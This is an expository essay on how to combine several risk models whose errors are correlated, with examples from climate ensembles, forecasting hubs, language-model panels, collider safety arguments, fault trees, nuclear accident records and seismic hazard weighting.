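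Models that agree because they are right should not be given less weight for agreeing. Suppose three models predict 3.0, 3.1 and 4.5, and the true value is 3.05. Equal weights give 3.53. A rule that treats the first two as near-copies and gives them the combined weight of one model gives 3.78, which is further from the true value. The errors of those two models, −0.05 and +0.05, show no sign of a common mistake. Abramowitz and colleagues make the same point about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Many climate models use these equations, but they should not be counted as one model for that reason, because the equations are well tested. Shared assumptions are harmful when they concern processes that observations do not constrain well.

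Correlated errors can also mislead if the observations contain randomness. A year's weather is partly chance, so even a perfect climate model will differ from the record. Suppose two models and the real climate vary by chance, independently and to the same extent. Each model's error is its own variation minus the real climate's. Both errors include the real climate's variation, so they have a correlation of 0.5 even though the models share nothing. Putting 0.5 into the formula would reduce twenty independent models to about two. Analysts can lessen this problem by comparing averages over several decades, where most of the chance variation cancels.

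### Family trees of climate models

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from climate research centres around the world. It accepts models from any centre willing to take part, so nobody designed the ensemble to cover the range of plausible models.

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, drew a family tree of climate models from their outputs alone, grouping models with similar patterns of temperature or rainfall. Models from the same institution were close together, as were models with the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5* (Knutti and colleagues, 2013) found that most models in the next round of the project, CMIP5, were strongly tied to their predecessors. The new ensemble was therefore not an independent check on the old one, although it agreed better with observations.

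Peter Kuma, Frida Bender and Aiden Jönsson traced the code instead. They concentrated on atmospheric physics because the treatment of clouds probably contributes most to the uncertainty about how much the planet will warm. In *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, Stanley (2023) reports that they sorted 167 models into 12 main families, and that models in the same family tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties.

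Model families also grow at different rates. The largest family in Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), *Supplement for 'Climate model code genealogy'*, is CCM, which had 3 configurations in CMIP3, 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6. An equal-weight average of all configurations therefore counts many near-duplicates as separate models.

### How many climate models are there?

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) tried to count the independent models among the 24 in CMIP3. They mapped each model's errors in 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, against observations from 1979 to 1999. The error maps were similar across models, with an average correlation between pairs of about 0.2 to 0.6 for most quantities.

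They then removed the error pattern common to the whole ensemble and estimated the effective number of models from the remaining errors. Two statistical methods gave about 7.5 and 9. When the common pattern was left in, the first method gave only three or four. Adding another model would have increased the total information by 1% to 1.5%, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent.

Copied code explains little of the similarity between models. Pennell and Reichler removed six models that had close relatives in the ensemble, and the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. The remaining similarity could come from anything the centres have in common, such as textbooks, grid sizes or gaps in knowledge. An analyst who removes every obvious copy can therefore still have an ensemble of heavily dependent models.

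Effective numbers from different methods are not comparable. The method that gave 7.5 uses the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix to calculate (Σλ)²/Σλ². If every pair of models has the same correlation r, this equals n/(1 + (n − 1)r²), a formula that *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for language models. Because r is squared, the result is higher than the earlier formula gives. Twenty models at r = 0.3 count as 7.4 by this method and 3 by the earlier one. The eigenvalue method measures how many distinct patterns of error the ensemble contains. The earlier formula measures how much averaging reduces the error, so its lower figure is the relevant one for the accuracy of an average.

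### Weighting by performance and independence

Benjamin Sanderson, Reto Knutti, Lukas Brunner and their colleagues developed a formula that gives more weight to accurate models and less to models with close relatives:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j. The analyst chooses σ_D and σ_S, which set how large a distance must be to matter, and then scales the weights to add up to 1.

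The numerator is larger for models that are closer to the observations. A model at a distance of σ_D gets a factor of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.018, about a twentieth as much. A larger σ_D makes the weights more similar.

The denominator is roughly the number of models similar to the one being weighted, including itself. It is about 1 for a model unlike any other and about 2 for each of two nearly identical models, which together get the weight of one. If three models are equally accurate and two are nearly identical, those two get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. This is sensible for copies, but it also made the estimate worse when the true value was 3.05. The formula measures similarity of outputs, so the denominator alone cannot distinguish two copies from two good models that agree. A small σ_S limits the penalty to models that are almost the same.

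The weights also depend on which outputs the analyst compares. Abramowitz and colleagues describe work by Nadja Herger and others, who chose subsets of models to match past observations. The best subset changed with the variable, the period and even the set of observations. Subsets chosen for average temperatures in 1956–2013 also did well in tests on the 21st century, but those chosen for temperature trends did not. Herger and others also found that choosing models for accuracy alone sometimes gave a worse average than choosing them at random, because the accurate models resembled one another.

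Climate scientists cannot yet check the weights against observations from late this century, so they use a model-as-truth test instead. They treat one model as the real climate, calculate weights for the others from its simulated past, and see whether the weighted average predicts its simulated future better than equal weights do. They repeat this with every model as the truth. Abramowitz and colleagues advise against using any weights that have not passed such a test, but they do not consider passing sufficient, because the test cannot detect an error that all the models share.

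### The models that warmed too fast

CMIP6, the round after CMIP5, showed why the composition of an ensemble matters. A model's climate sensitivity is the long-run warming it predicts if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, Zelinka and colleagues (2020) found sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in 27 of the new models, with ten above 4.5 °C. They traced the increase since CMIP5 mainly to how the models represent clouds. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also considered past climates and observed warming, put the Earth's sensitivity very likely between 2 and 5 °C and likely between 2.5 and 4 °C. Several of the most sensitive models also overestimated the warming of recent decades.

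A plain average over CMIP6 would therefore have raised the projections largely because of how some models treat clouds. Family membership was part of the reason. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) report in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* that some families tend to run warm or cold in both CMIP5 and CMIP6. Kuma (2023) reports in *Climate Model Code Genealogy* that weighting the models by family or shared code partly reconciles the sensitivities of the two rounds. Part of the apparent change in scientific opinion thus came from a change in how many models each family contributed.

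*Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (Brunner et al., 2020) applied the formula above, with past warming as one measure of performance. For a very-high-emissions scenario, the weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 °C. The IPCC also did not rely on the plain average for its main temperature projections. Both corrections were possible because scientists had decades of measured warming to compare with the models.

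### The case for equal weights

When models are about equally good but the best weights are uncertain, an analyst can lose much more by estimating the weights than by using equal ones. Suppose two models have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weights are 0.545 and 0.455, which give the average a variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.550, less than 1% worse. But an analyst who misjudges a short record and chooses 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.688, 25% worse than equal weights.

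The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested simple combinations on a large scale. More than 90 research groups sent it weekly forecasts in a common format. For deaths, the Hub averaged the eligible forecasts with equal weights until July 2020, then took their median. Cramer, Ray and colleagues compared this ensemble with 27 models that had forecast regularly in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022). The ensemble was the most consistently accurate from April 2020 to October 2021, and a third of the individual models did no better than a naive baseline.

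*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* (Ray et al., 2023) tested weighting forecasts by past accuracy. This helped in some settings where certain teams did consistently well. But the best teams often changed over time, and some forecasts were occasionally far out of line with the reported data. Ray and colleagues considered the equally weighted median a good choice for public health decisions because a single extreme forecast has little effect on it.

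Climate research offers some support for this. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset of models predicted significantly better than the full ensemble. As a compromise for general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend taking one model from each institution and weighting these equally, except that they would leave out copies submitted by different institutions and keep clearly distinct models from the same institution.

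The Hub's success is evidence for using equal weights rather than unreliable ones, but it is weaker evidence about dependence between models. A median does not protect against an error that most of the teams share, such as a common assumption about how people will behave during a new wave. The Hub could also score its forecasts within weeks, and their errors were three to five times larger at 20 weeks ahead than at one week.

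### Language models as experts

Human experts on new risks are scarce and expensive, so some studies of AI risk use language models as simulated experts. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop with 22 specialists where this idea came up. They warn of circularity when language models estimate the risks of systems much like themselves. They also write that confidence should increase when risk models built on different assumptions converge, but this is true only to the extent that the models' errors are independent.

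Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

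Later studies measured the correlation of errors, from which the effective number follows:

| Task | Answers combined | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating quantities | 30 from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Estimating quantities | 30 from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasting events | 3 from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Classifying software | 5 from different models | 0.52 | 1.6 |
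| Judging which answer is better | 10 from small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Judging which answer is better | 3 from GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The estimates of quantities come from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), and the forecasts come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). The software result comes from *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), and the two results on judging come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026).

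Some of the 0.77 correlation between the models' forecasting errors must come from chance in the outcomes. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and is the same for every forecaster. If many events each have a 50% chance, and two forecasters independently miss that figure by about 10 percentage points each time, their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both errors include the same chance outcome. This complicates Spiro's contrast between the 0.77 and the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. The result for quantities doesn't have this problem because those questions have fixed answers, though a wrong answer key would affect all the models alike.

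Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment is also the closest to what a simulated expert does. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. Three rounds of debate, in which the models saw one another's answers, reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but hardly changed the error common to all of a model's answers. An observer who saw only the final answers would have taken the agreement for a strong consensus. These models were small, but Hossain and colleagues found shared errors in newer ones too. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91% to 93% of pairs of answers correctly, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would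 have.

A higher effective number does not guarantee a better answer, because the formula assumes that the models are equally good. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones and got an effective number of 3.8. The majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A vote can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

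Analysts can do better than a plain vote if they have enough past questions with known answers. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 language models and used 160 settled questions to fit weights for combining them. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than any single model or simple average. But analysts assessing AI catastrophe have no settled cases from which to learn such weights.

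The number of answers from a panel of simulated experts is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. If each answer is typically wrong by a factor of 10, the average of 30 independent answers, taken on a logarithmic scale, would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.5. With the correlation of 0.59 for different models, the factor is 6, and with 0.91 for one model asked 30 times, it is 9. Analysts who use such a panel should report it as one or two opinions and give the average a correspondingly wide range.

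## Scenarios and pathways missing from every model

An analyst can widen the range around an average to allow for errors that the models share. But if every model leaves out the same scenario, the results don't show how much wider the range should be. The weights don't help either, because each one is the probability that a model is right, assuming that one of the models considered is right. Experts who give model A (independent failures) a weight of 0.8 and model B (a shared cause) a weight of 0.2 consider A four times as credible as B. They could choose those weights whether they were 99% sure or only 50% sure that one of the two was right.

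Leaving out a pathway always makes the total risk too low. The fire from the earlier example, which bypasses both safeguards, adds about 0.0002 under either model, so the combined risk is 0.00048 instead of 0.00028. Leaving out a rival model can make the estimate too high or too low. For example, if operators always check the second safeguard as soon as the first one fails, double failures may be even rarer than model A predicts.

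### The chance that the analysis is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a simple way to allow for errors of any kind, including omissions. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe X on the condition that the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) P(sound) + P(X | flawed) P(flawed)

Suppose a report calculates the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, to the risk, so the overall risk is about 100 times the calculated one. Refining the calculation hardly matters, since even a calculated risk of zero would lower the total by only 1%.

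The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If the report had calculated a risk of 10%, the same allowance for flaws would make almost no difference. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower. That is possible, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it could rise by far more.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it could produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing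 an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument after the collider had run for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. Their corrected limit on the risk was still below one in a trillion per year. This case shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, and that the argument's conclusion can still be correct.

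A later report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three safety arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. First, any black holes should evaporate. Second, if they did not, they could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests they could not do. Third, if they could, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still see. If each argument had a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The real figure would be higher, because arguments that use the same physics are not fully independent. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a co-author of the report spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for any chain of human reasoning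 to support.

### Are the two extra numbers only guesses?

The formula relies on guesses for both P(flawed) and P(X | flawed). Ord and colleagues offer some data on P(flawed). One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though these were mostly rounding and copying mistakes. Based on these figures, one in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the probability of a serious flaw, but the data come from ordinary papers rather than safety reports.

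No comparable data exist for P(X | flawed), and the answer depends heavily on it. With a calculated risk of one in a billion and a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the results are:

| Risk if the analysis is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues use the first row in their own illustration. They accept that people have very little idea what the risk given a flaw should be for a collider, so they ask how low it would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. There is a substantive reason to think the risk is low, although it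 doesn't establish how low: a flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and a disaster would still require stable black holes that grow quickly inside the Earth.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers more generally, arguing that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to make the guesses explicit, but it does not make them accurate. The formula is therefore better grounds for rejecting one in a billion as the overall risk than for replacing it with one in ten million.

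### Experiments with incomplete fault trees

An expert who reviews a fault tree might be expected to notice when a large part of it is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012) with a tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group of participants saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how often each branch would be to blame:

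| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | – |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |

If the participants had allowed for the missing branches, they would have raised "all other problems" to 47% with the first pruned tree and 61% with the second. They moved only about a sixth of the missing probability to that category in the first case and just over a quarter in the second, and assigned the rest to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics did better, but still raised the category by only about half as much as they should have.

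Psychologists disagree about why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may find it hard to think of causes that aren't shown (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a listed branch (ambiguity). They may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes (credibility). That trust would often be reasonable, but it is dangerous if the person who drew the tree was relying on reviewers to find omissions.

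*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) proposes another explanation, that people start by giving every listed branch an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, so pruning the tree raises the starting point for every remaining branch, including "all other problems". *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a related experiment, supported the general effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

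In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate than those who knew less, but even they did not adjust fully for the omitted branches. Analysts who want an expert to judge whether a tree is complete should therefore ask the expert to list possible causes before showing them the finished tree.

### Calculated and observed reactor accidents

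Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare calculated risks with a long record. The usual measure is the frequency of core damage, meaning overheating severe enough to damage the fuel and threaten a large release of radioactivity. The record includes accidents whether or not analysts had thought of the pathways that led to them.

*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, including three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan after the 2011 tsunami. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts only five, the three at Fukushima plus Chernobyl (1986) and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) lists several other counts. *Beware of the Assumptions*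 (Apostolakis, 2014) gives the American record of core damage and the average frequency calculated for 61 American reactors.

| Basis | Accidents | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest count in Siu and colleagues | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | about 15,000 | 3,000 |
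| American reactors only | 1 | 3,839 | 3,800 |
| Calculated, average American reactor | – | – | 21,000 |
| Calculated by the maker, new European design (EPR) | – | – | 1.4 million |

Raju concludes that the accident record rules out the manufacturers' figures almost with certainty, even if reactors have become up to 50 times safer. But those figures are for new designs, and the accidents happened at older ones. The result also depends on the limit of 50. A 50-fold improvement would put the current frequency at about one in 24,000 reactor-years, still roughly 60 times the figure for the EPR, so the limit largely excludes the manufacturers' claim from the start. The calculation is a good reason to ask for evidence of a much larger improvement, but it cannot show that none has occurred.

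Apostolakis, then a member of the NRC, objected to using the accident record at all, because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable, although regulators demanded major changes after each accident. He compared this to estimating the risk of being US president. Four assassinations in 211 years give a 1.9% chance of being killed each year, 48 times a firefighter's risk of death at work, but nobody would use that figure for a modern president. Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, accept the objection but still see some value in comparing model results with the record, because a large gap can prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

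The gap is more surprising if the Fukushima accidents count as three than if they count as one. If every reactor in the world had the average accident frequency calculated for American reactors, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years would be 0.7. If accidents were also independent, the chance of eight or more would be about one in a million, and the chance of six or more about one in 10,000. If only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are counted, with Fukushima as one accident, the relevant chance is that of three or more, which is 3.6%. Raju is right that an average rate per reactor should include all three damaged reactors at Fukushima. But one tsunami damaged them all, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence against the calculations. The American record alone is compatible with the calculated average, which implies a 16% chance of at least one accident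 in that record.

We cannot tell from the record how much of the gap comes from missing pathways and how much from later improvements in safety. Individual accidents provide clearer evidence of missing pathways. The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju notes that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about one in 100 billion. The *Reactor Safety Study* included only a cursory analysis of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and detailed fire models came later. Around 1990, a French study found that accidents during shutdown could be about as frequent as accidents at full power, which led the NRC to study shutdown accidents too.

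According to Siu and colleagues, published ranges for core-damage frequency typically include only parameter uncertainty, and analysts typically do not quantify completeness uncertainty. Early expert estimates of how often accidents begin were higher than later statistics. Analysts can therefore overestimate how often the events on their list occur while still missing important ones.

### The catch-all

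A natural remedy is to add one more hypothesis to the list, that none of the listed models is true. Philosophers call this the catch-all. Suppose the experts give it a weight of 0.1 and scale the others down to 0.72 for model A and 0.18 for model B. The combined risk is then 0.00025 plus a tenth of the risk under the catch-all, which is unknown, so the experts still cannot calculate the total. If the risk under the catch-all is 0.0001, the total is 0.00026, but if it is 0.01, the total is 0.00125, nearly five times as high.

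Data do not solve this problem, because nobody can calculate the catch-all's likelihood, the probability it gives to the data. This is an average over all the unlisted models, weighted by their probabilities, and nobody has formulated those models. As before, 2,000 demands without a double failure raise the odds on model A against model B from 4 to 1 to about 24 to 1, and adding a catch-all does not change that. But the catch-all's probability could end up anywhere between 0 and 0.14, depending on how well the unlisted models predict the record. Bayes' theorem therefore still ranks the listed models but no longer gives their absolute probabilities.

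Grossi (2025) illustrates the difficulty of quantifying what a model leaves out in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an argument about surviving powerful AI. If disaster requires four barriers to fail, each with a probability of 50%, the risk is 6.25%. Adding a catch-all for unknown barriers, also with a 50% chance of failing, lowers the risk to 3.1%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate barriers, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.4%. Grossi, citing the philosopher Abner Shimony, concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range. This catch-all can only lower the risk because it contains only unknown protections. A reactor's catch-all also has to include unknown routes to harm, so it could raise or lower the risk.

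Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed keeping a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the listed hypotheses is true, but leaving its probability as an unspecified symbol. All other probabilities are then conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. A new hypothesis takes its probability from the catch-all, and analysts can compare it with the old data. This makes the limits of the calculation explicit, but a regulator deciding whether a plant is safe enough needs an unconditional probability or a substitute for one.

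When a new hypothesis appears, the simplest way to adjust the old weights is to keep the ratios between them, a rule from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. If a new model C is given a weight of 0.1, the weights of A and B fall to 0.72 and 0.18, which keeps their ratio at 4 to 1. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require this rule, because becoming aware of a possibility can also change how credible the old hypotheses look. For instance, an analyst may realise that both safeguards could contain parts from the same faulty batch. If nobody at the plant had considered this either, the engineers' assurance that the safeguards are independent is less reliable, and model B, in which the safeguards share a maintenance crew, becomes more credible relative to model A.

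Analysts can sometimes bound the risk without listing the pathways. After n similar demands without harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 3/n by a standard rule of thumb. For 2,000 demands the limit is 0.0015. This covers fires and anything else that nobody has thought of, provided that future demands resemble past ones. But it is more than five times the experts' estimate of 0.00028, and lowering it to that level would take nearly 11,000 demands without harm.

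### Looking for what is missing

Near misses are far more common than accidents and can reveal missing scenarios before anyone is hurt. In precursor analysis, engineers take a near miss at a reactor and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years gives an estimate of the accident frequency. Suppose 2,000 reactor-years produce 20 events with a 0.1% chance of leading to core damage and one event with a 10% chance. The probabilities add up to 0.12, with five-sixths of that coming from the one serious event, and the estimated frequency is 0.00006 per reactor-year.

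Wheatley and colleagues applied this method to the American record and found that the estimated frequency fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, and that recent precursors support calculated frequencies below one in 10,000 reactor-years. This evidence for the current calculations is stronger than the evidence against them from the count of past accidents, because it reflects how reactors have changed. However, to calculate the chance that a near miss would have got worse, engineers usually use the same kind of risk model that they want to check. Wheatley and colleagues also warn that the method may not fully capture rare events beyond what a plant was designed to withstand.

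They also cite a finding that the NRC's risk models did not capture 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. These events had already happened at ordinary plants, so the models omitted more than exotic disasters.

Analysts can also search for missing scenarios systematically. In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant's design one pipe or vessel at a time. For each one, the team combines quantities such as flow and pressure with prompts such as "none", "more", "less" and "reverse", then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. The prompts help people think of possibilities they might miss when reviewing a finished tree. But the team examines only what is on the drawings, so it can easily miss a wave that floods every generator or a crew that works on both safeguards.

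Analysts can reserve part of the permitted risk for scenarios that every search misses. They can use records of past omissions to estimate how large the reserve should be. In the two safeguards example, unlisted pathways might account for 30% of the events that could lead to harm, as they did among the American precursors. If these pathways are as dangerous as the listed ones on average, the total risk is 0.00028 ÷ 0.7, or 0.0004. If they are twice as dangerous, it is 0.00052. With a safety limit of 0.0005, the plant passes only under the first assumption.

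## Using several models to make one decision

Even without a reserve for missing scenarios, it is unclear whether the plant in the two safeguards example meets a limit of 0.0005. Model A (independent failures, weight 0.8) puts the risk at a fifth of the limit, while model B (a shared cause, weight 0.2) puts it at twice the limit. The verdict depends on how the analyst summarises the two results:

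| Summary of the risk | Value | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0001 | Yes |
| Weighted mean | 0.00028 | Yes |
| 85th percentile | 0.001 | No |
| Highest result | 0.001 | No |

A decision-maker who sees only one row cannot know that another row would reverse the decision. The report should therefore include both results and their weights, but the decision-maker still needs a rule for turning them into a yes or no.

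### The mean or a percentile

Earthquake engineers face this choice whenever a logic tree produces a family of hazard curves and they have to design for one level of shaking. In 2005 the journal *Earthquake Spectra* published opinions on both sides. McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that if a single figure is required, the mean is always preferable, because it fits modern interpretations of probability, existing safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Cost-benefit analysis uses expected loss, which is proportional to the probability of harm, so two plants with the same mean risk and the same possible damage have the same expected loss, however much their models' estimates differ.

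Others, including Abrahamson and Bommer, describe the hazard by percentiles instead of the mean, usually the 85th or 90th when a single figure is needed. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, also count Bommer and Scherbaum among the defenders of percentiles. One argument for this view is that a site has one true hazard, and a percentile expresses how confident the analysts are that the true hazard is no higher. The mean does not correspond to a fixed level of confidence. If the hazard has a lognormal distribution and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 1, the mean is at the 69th percentile. If the standard deviation is 3, the mean is at the 93rd, because a few extreme branches pull it up. Marzocchi and colleagues treat the mean as just one possible summary and would show users the whole distribution.

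One weakness of percentiles is that they do not reflect how bad the results beyond them are. Suppose model B had a weight of 0.14 and gave a risk of 0.01. The 85th percentile would be 0.0001, well within the limit, but the mean would be 0.0015, three times the limit.

Second, percentiles depend on which uncertainties the analysts treat as randomness. If a careless crew works on both safeguards on a random fifth of occasions, the risk is known to be 0.00028, and every percentile equals that number. If the crew works there always or never, and analysts give "always" a 20% chance, the mean is the same but the 85th percentile is 0.001. In earthquake studies the choice between these descriptions is often arbitrary, which led the National Academies panel to object to decisions based on percentiles. The panel compared the two kinds of uncertainty to a coin before the toss and after it has landed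 out of sight, and a person should bet the same way in both cases.

The panel cited a 1995 result by Daniele Veneziano that decisions should depend only on the mean if it will stay constant over the project's lifetime, but should also allow for future changes in the mean if new knowledge may change it. Suppose a design change costs £1 million now or £10 million after the plant opens, and a later inspection will show which model is right. There is a 20% chance that the estimate will rise to 0.001 and the regulator will demand the change, so waiting has an expected cost of £2 million. Making the change now is cheaper, even for someone who cares only about expected cost.

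The panel suggested showing each expert's mean as a rough guide to how far the overall mean might move. In the earlier panel of five, four experts would report 0.00028 and the fifth 0.001, so the regulator would see that one of the five would refuse the plant a licence. This also keeps each figure attributable to one expert. Zanetti and colleagues warn that dividing the work among many experts can produce a final estimate that is "no one's model", for which nobody is clearly responsible.

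The mean is better for comparing expected costs, provided the weights can reasonably be treated as probabilities. Using a percentile is better understood as a policy about how cautious to be. A regulator should choose between the mean and a percentile when setting the limit, because a limit of 0.0005 is usually stricter when applied to the 85th percentile than to the mean.

### Confidence instead of exact weights

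Both summaries need exact weights, which Zanetti thinks the evidence seldom supports. The most promising defence of exact weights, in Zanetti's view, is that a risk analysis must communicate the uncertainty even though the experts' judgements are vague. Zanetti accepts this but concludes that a set of probabilities would communicate the uncertainty better.

A better defence of weights is that decisions often do not require exact ones. In the safeguards example, the mean risk stays within the limit unless model B's weight exceeds 0.44. Experts who give B a weight of 0.2 do not have to justify choosing 0.2 over 0.25, only the claim that B is clearly less likely than A. This defence fails when the mean risk is close to the limit.

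Zanetti's alternative is the confidence approach of Brian Hill and Richard Bradley. Analysts arrange possible values of the risk in nested sets, and are more confident that the risk lies in a larger set than in a smaller one inside it. For the safeguards, they might have low confidence that the risk is about 0.0001, medium confidence that it is about 0.0001 or about 0.001, and high confidence that it is no more than 0.002. They rank these claims without saying how much more confident they are in one than in another.

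The choice of set then depends on the stakes. The narrowest set may be enough for deciding how many spare parts to stock, but a licensing decision needs a wider one. The decision-maker then applies a rule to the chosen set, such as picking the option whose worst expected result is least bad. On the widest set above, the plant does not meet the limit, because 0.002 is four times too high.

Zanetti applies the approach to Italy's seismic hazard model, MPS19, which combines 11 models of how often earthquakes occur. For magnitude 4.5, their estimates run from about 3 to 17 earthquakes a year, with a weighted mean of 5.7. The two models that the experts scored highest give about 4.75 and 6.1. In Zanetti's reading, the panel believes that the rate is close to one of those two figures, and does not believe that it is in between, at 5.4 for example. A set with a gap in the middle represents this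 belief, which the mean obscures.

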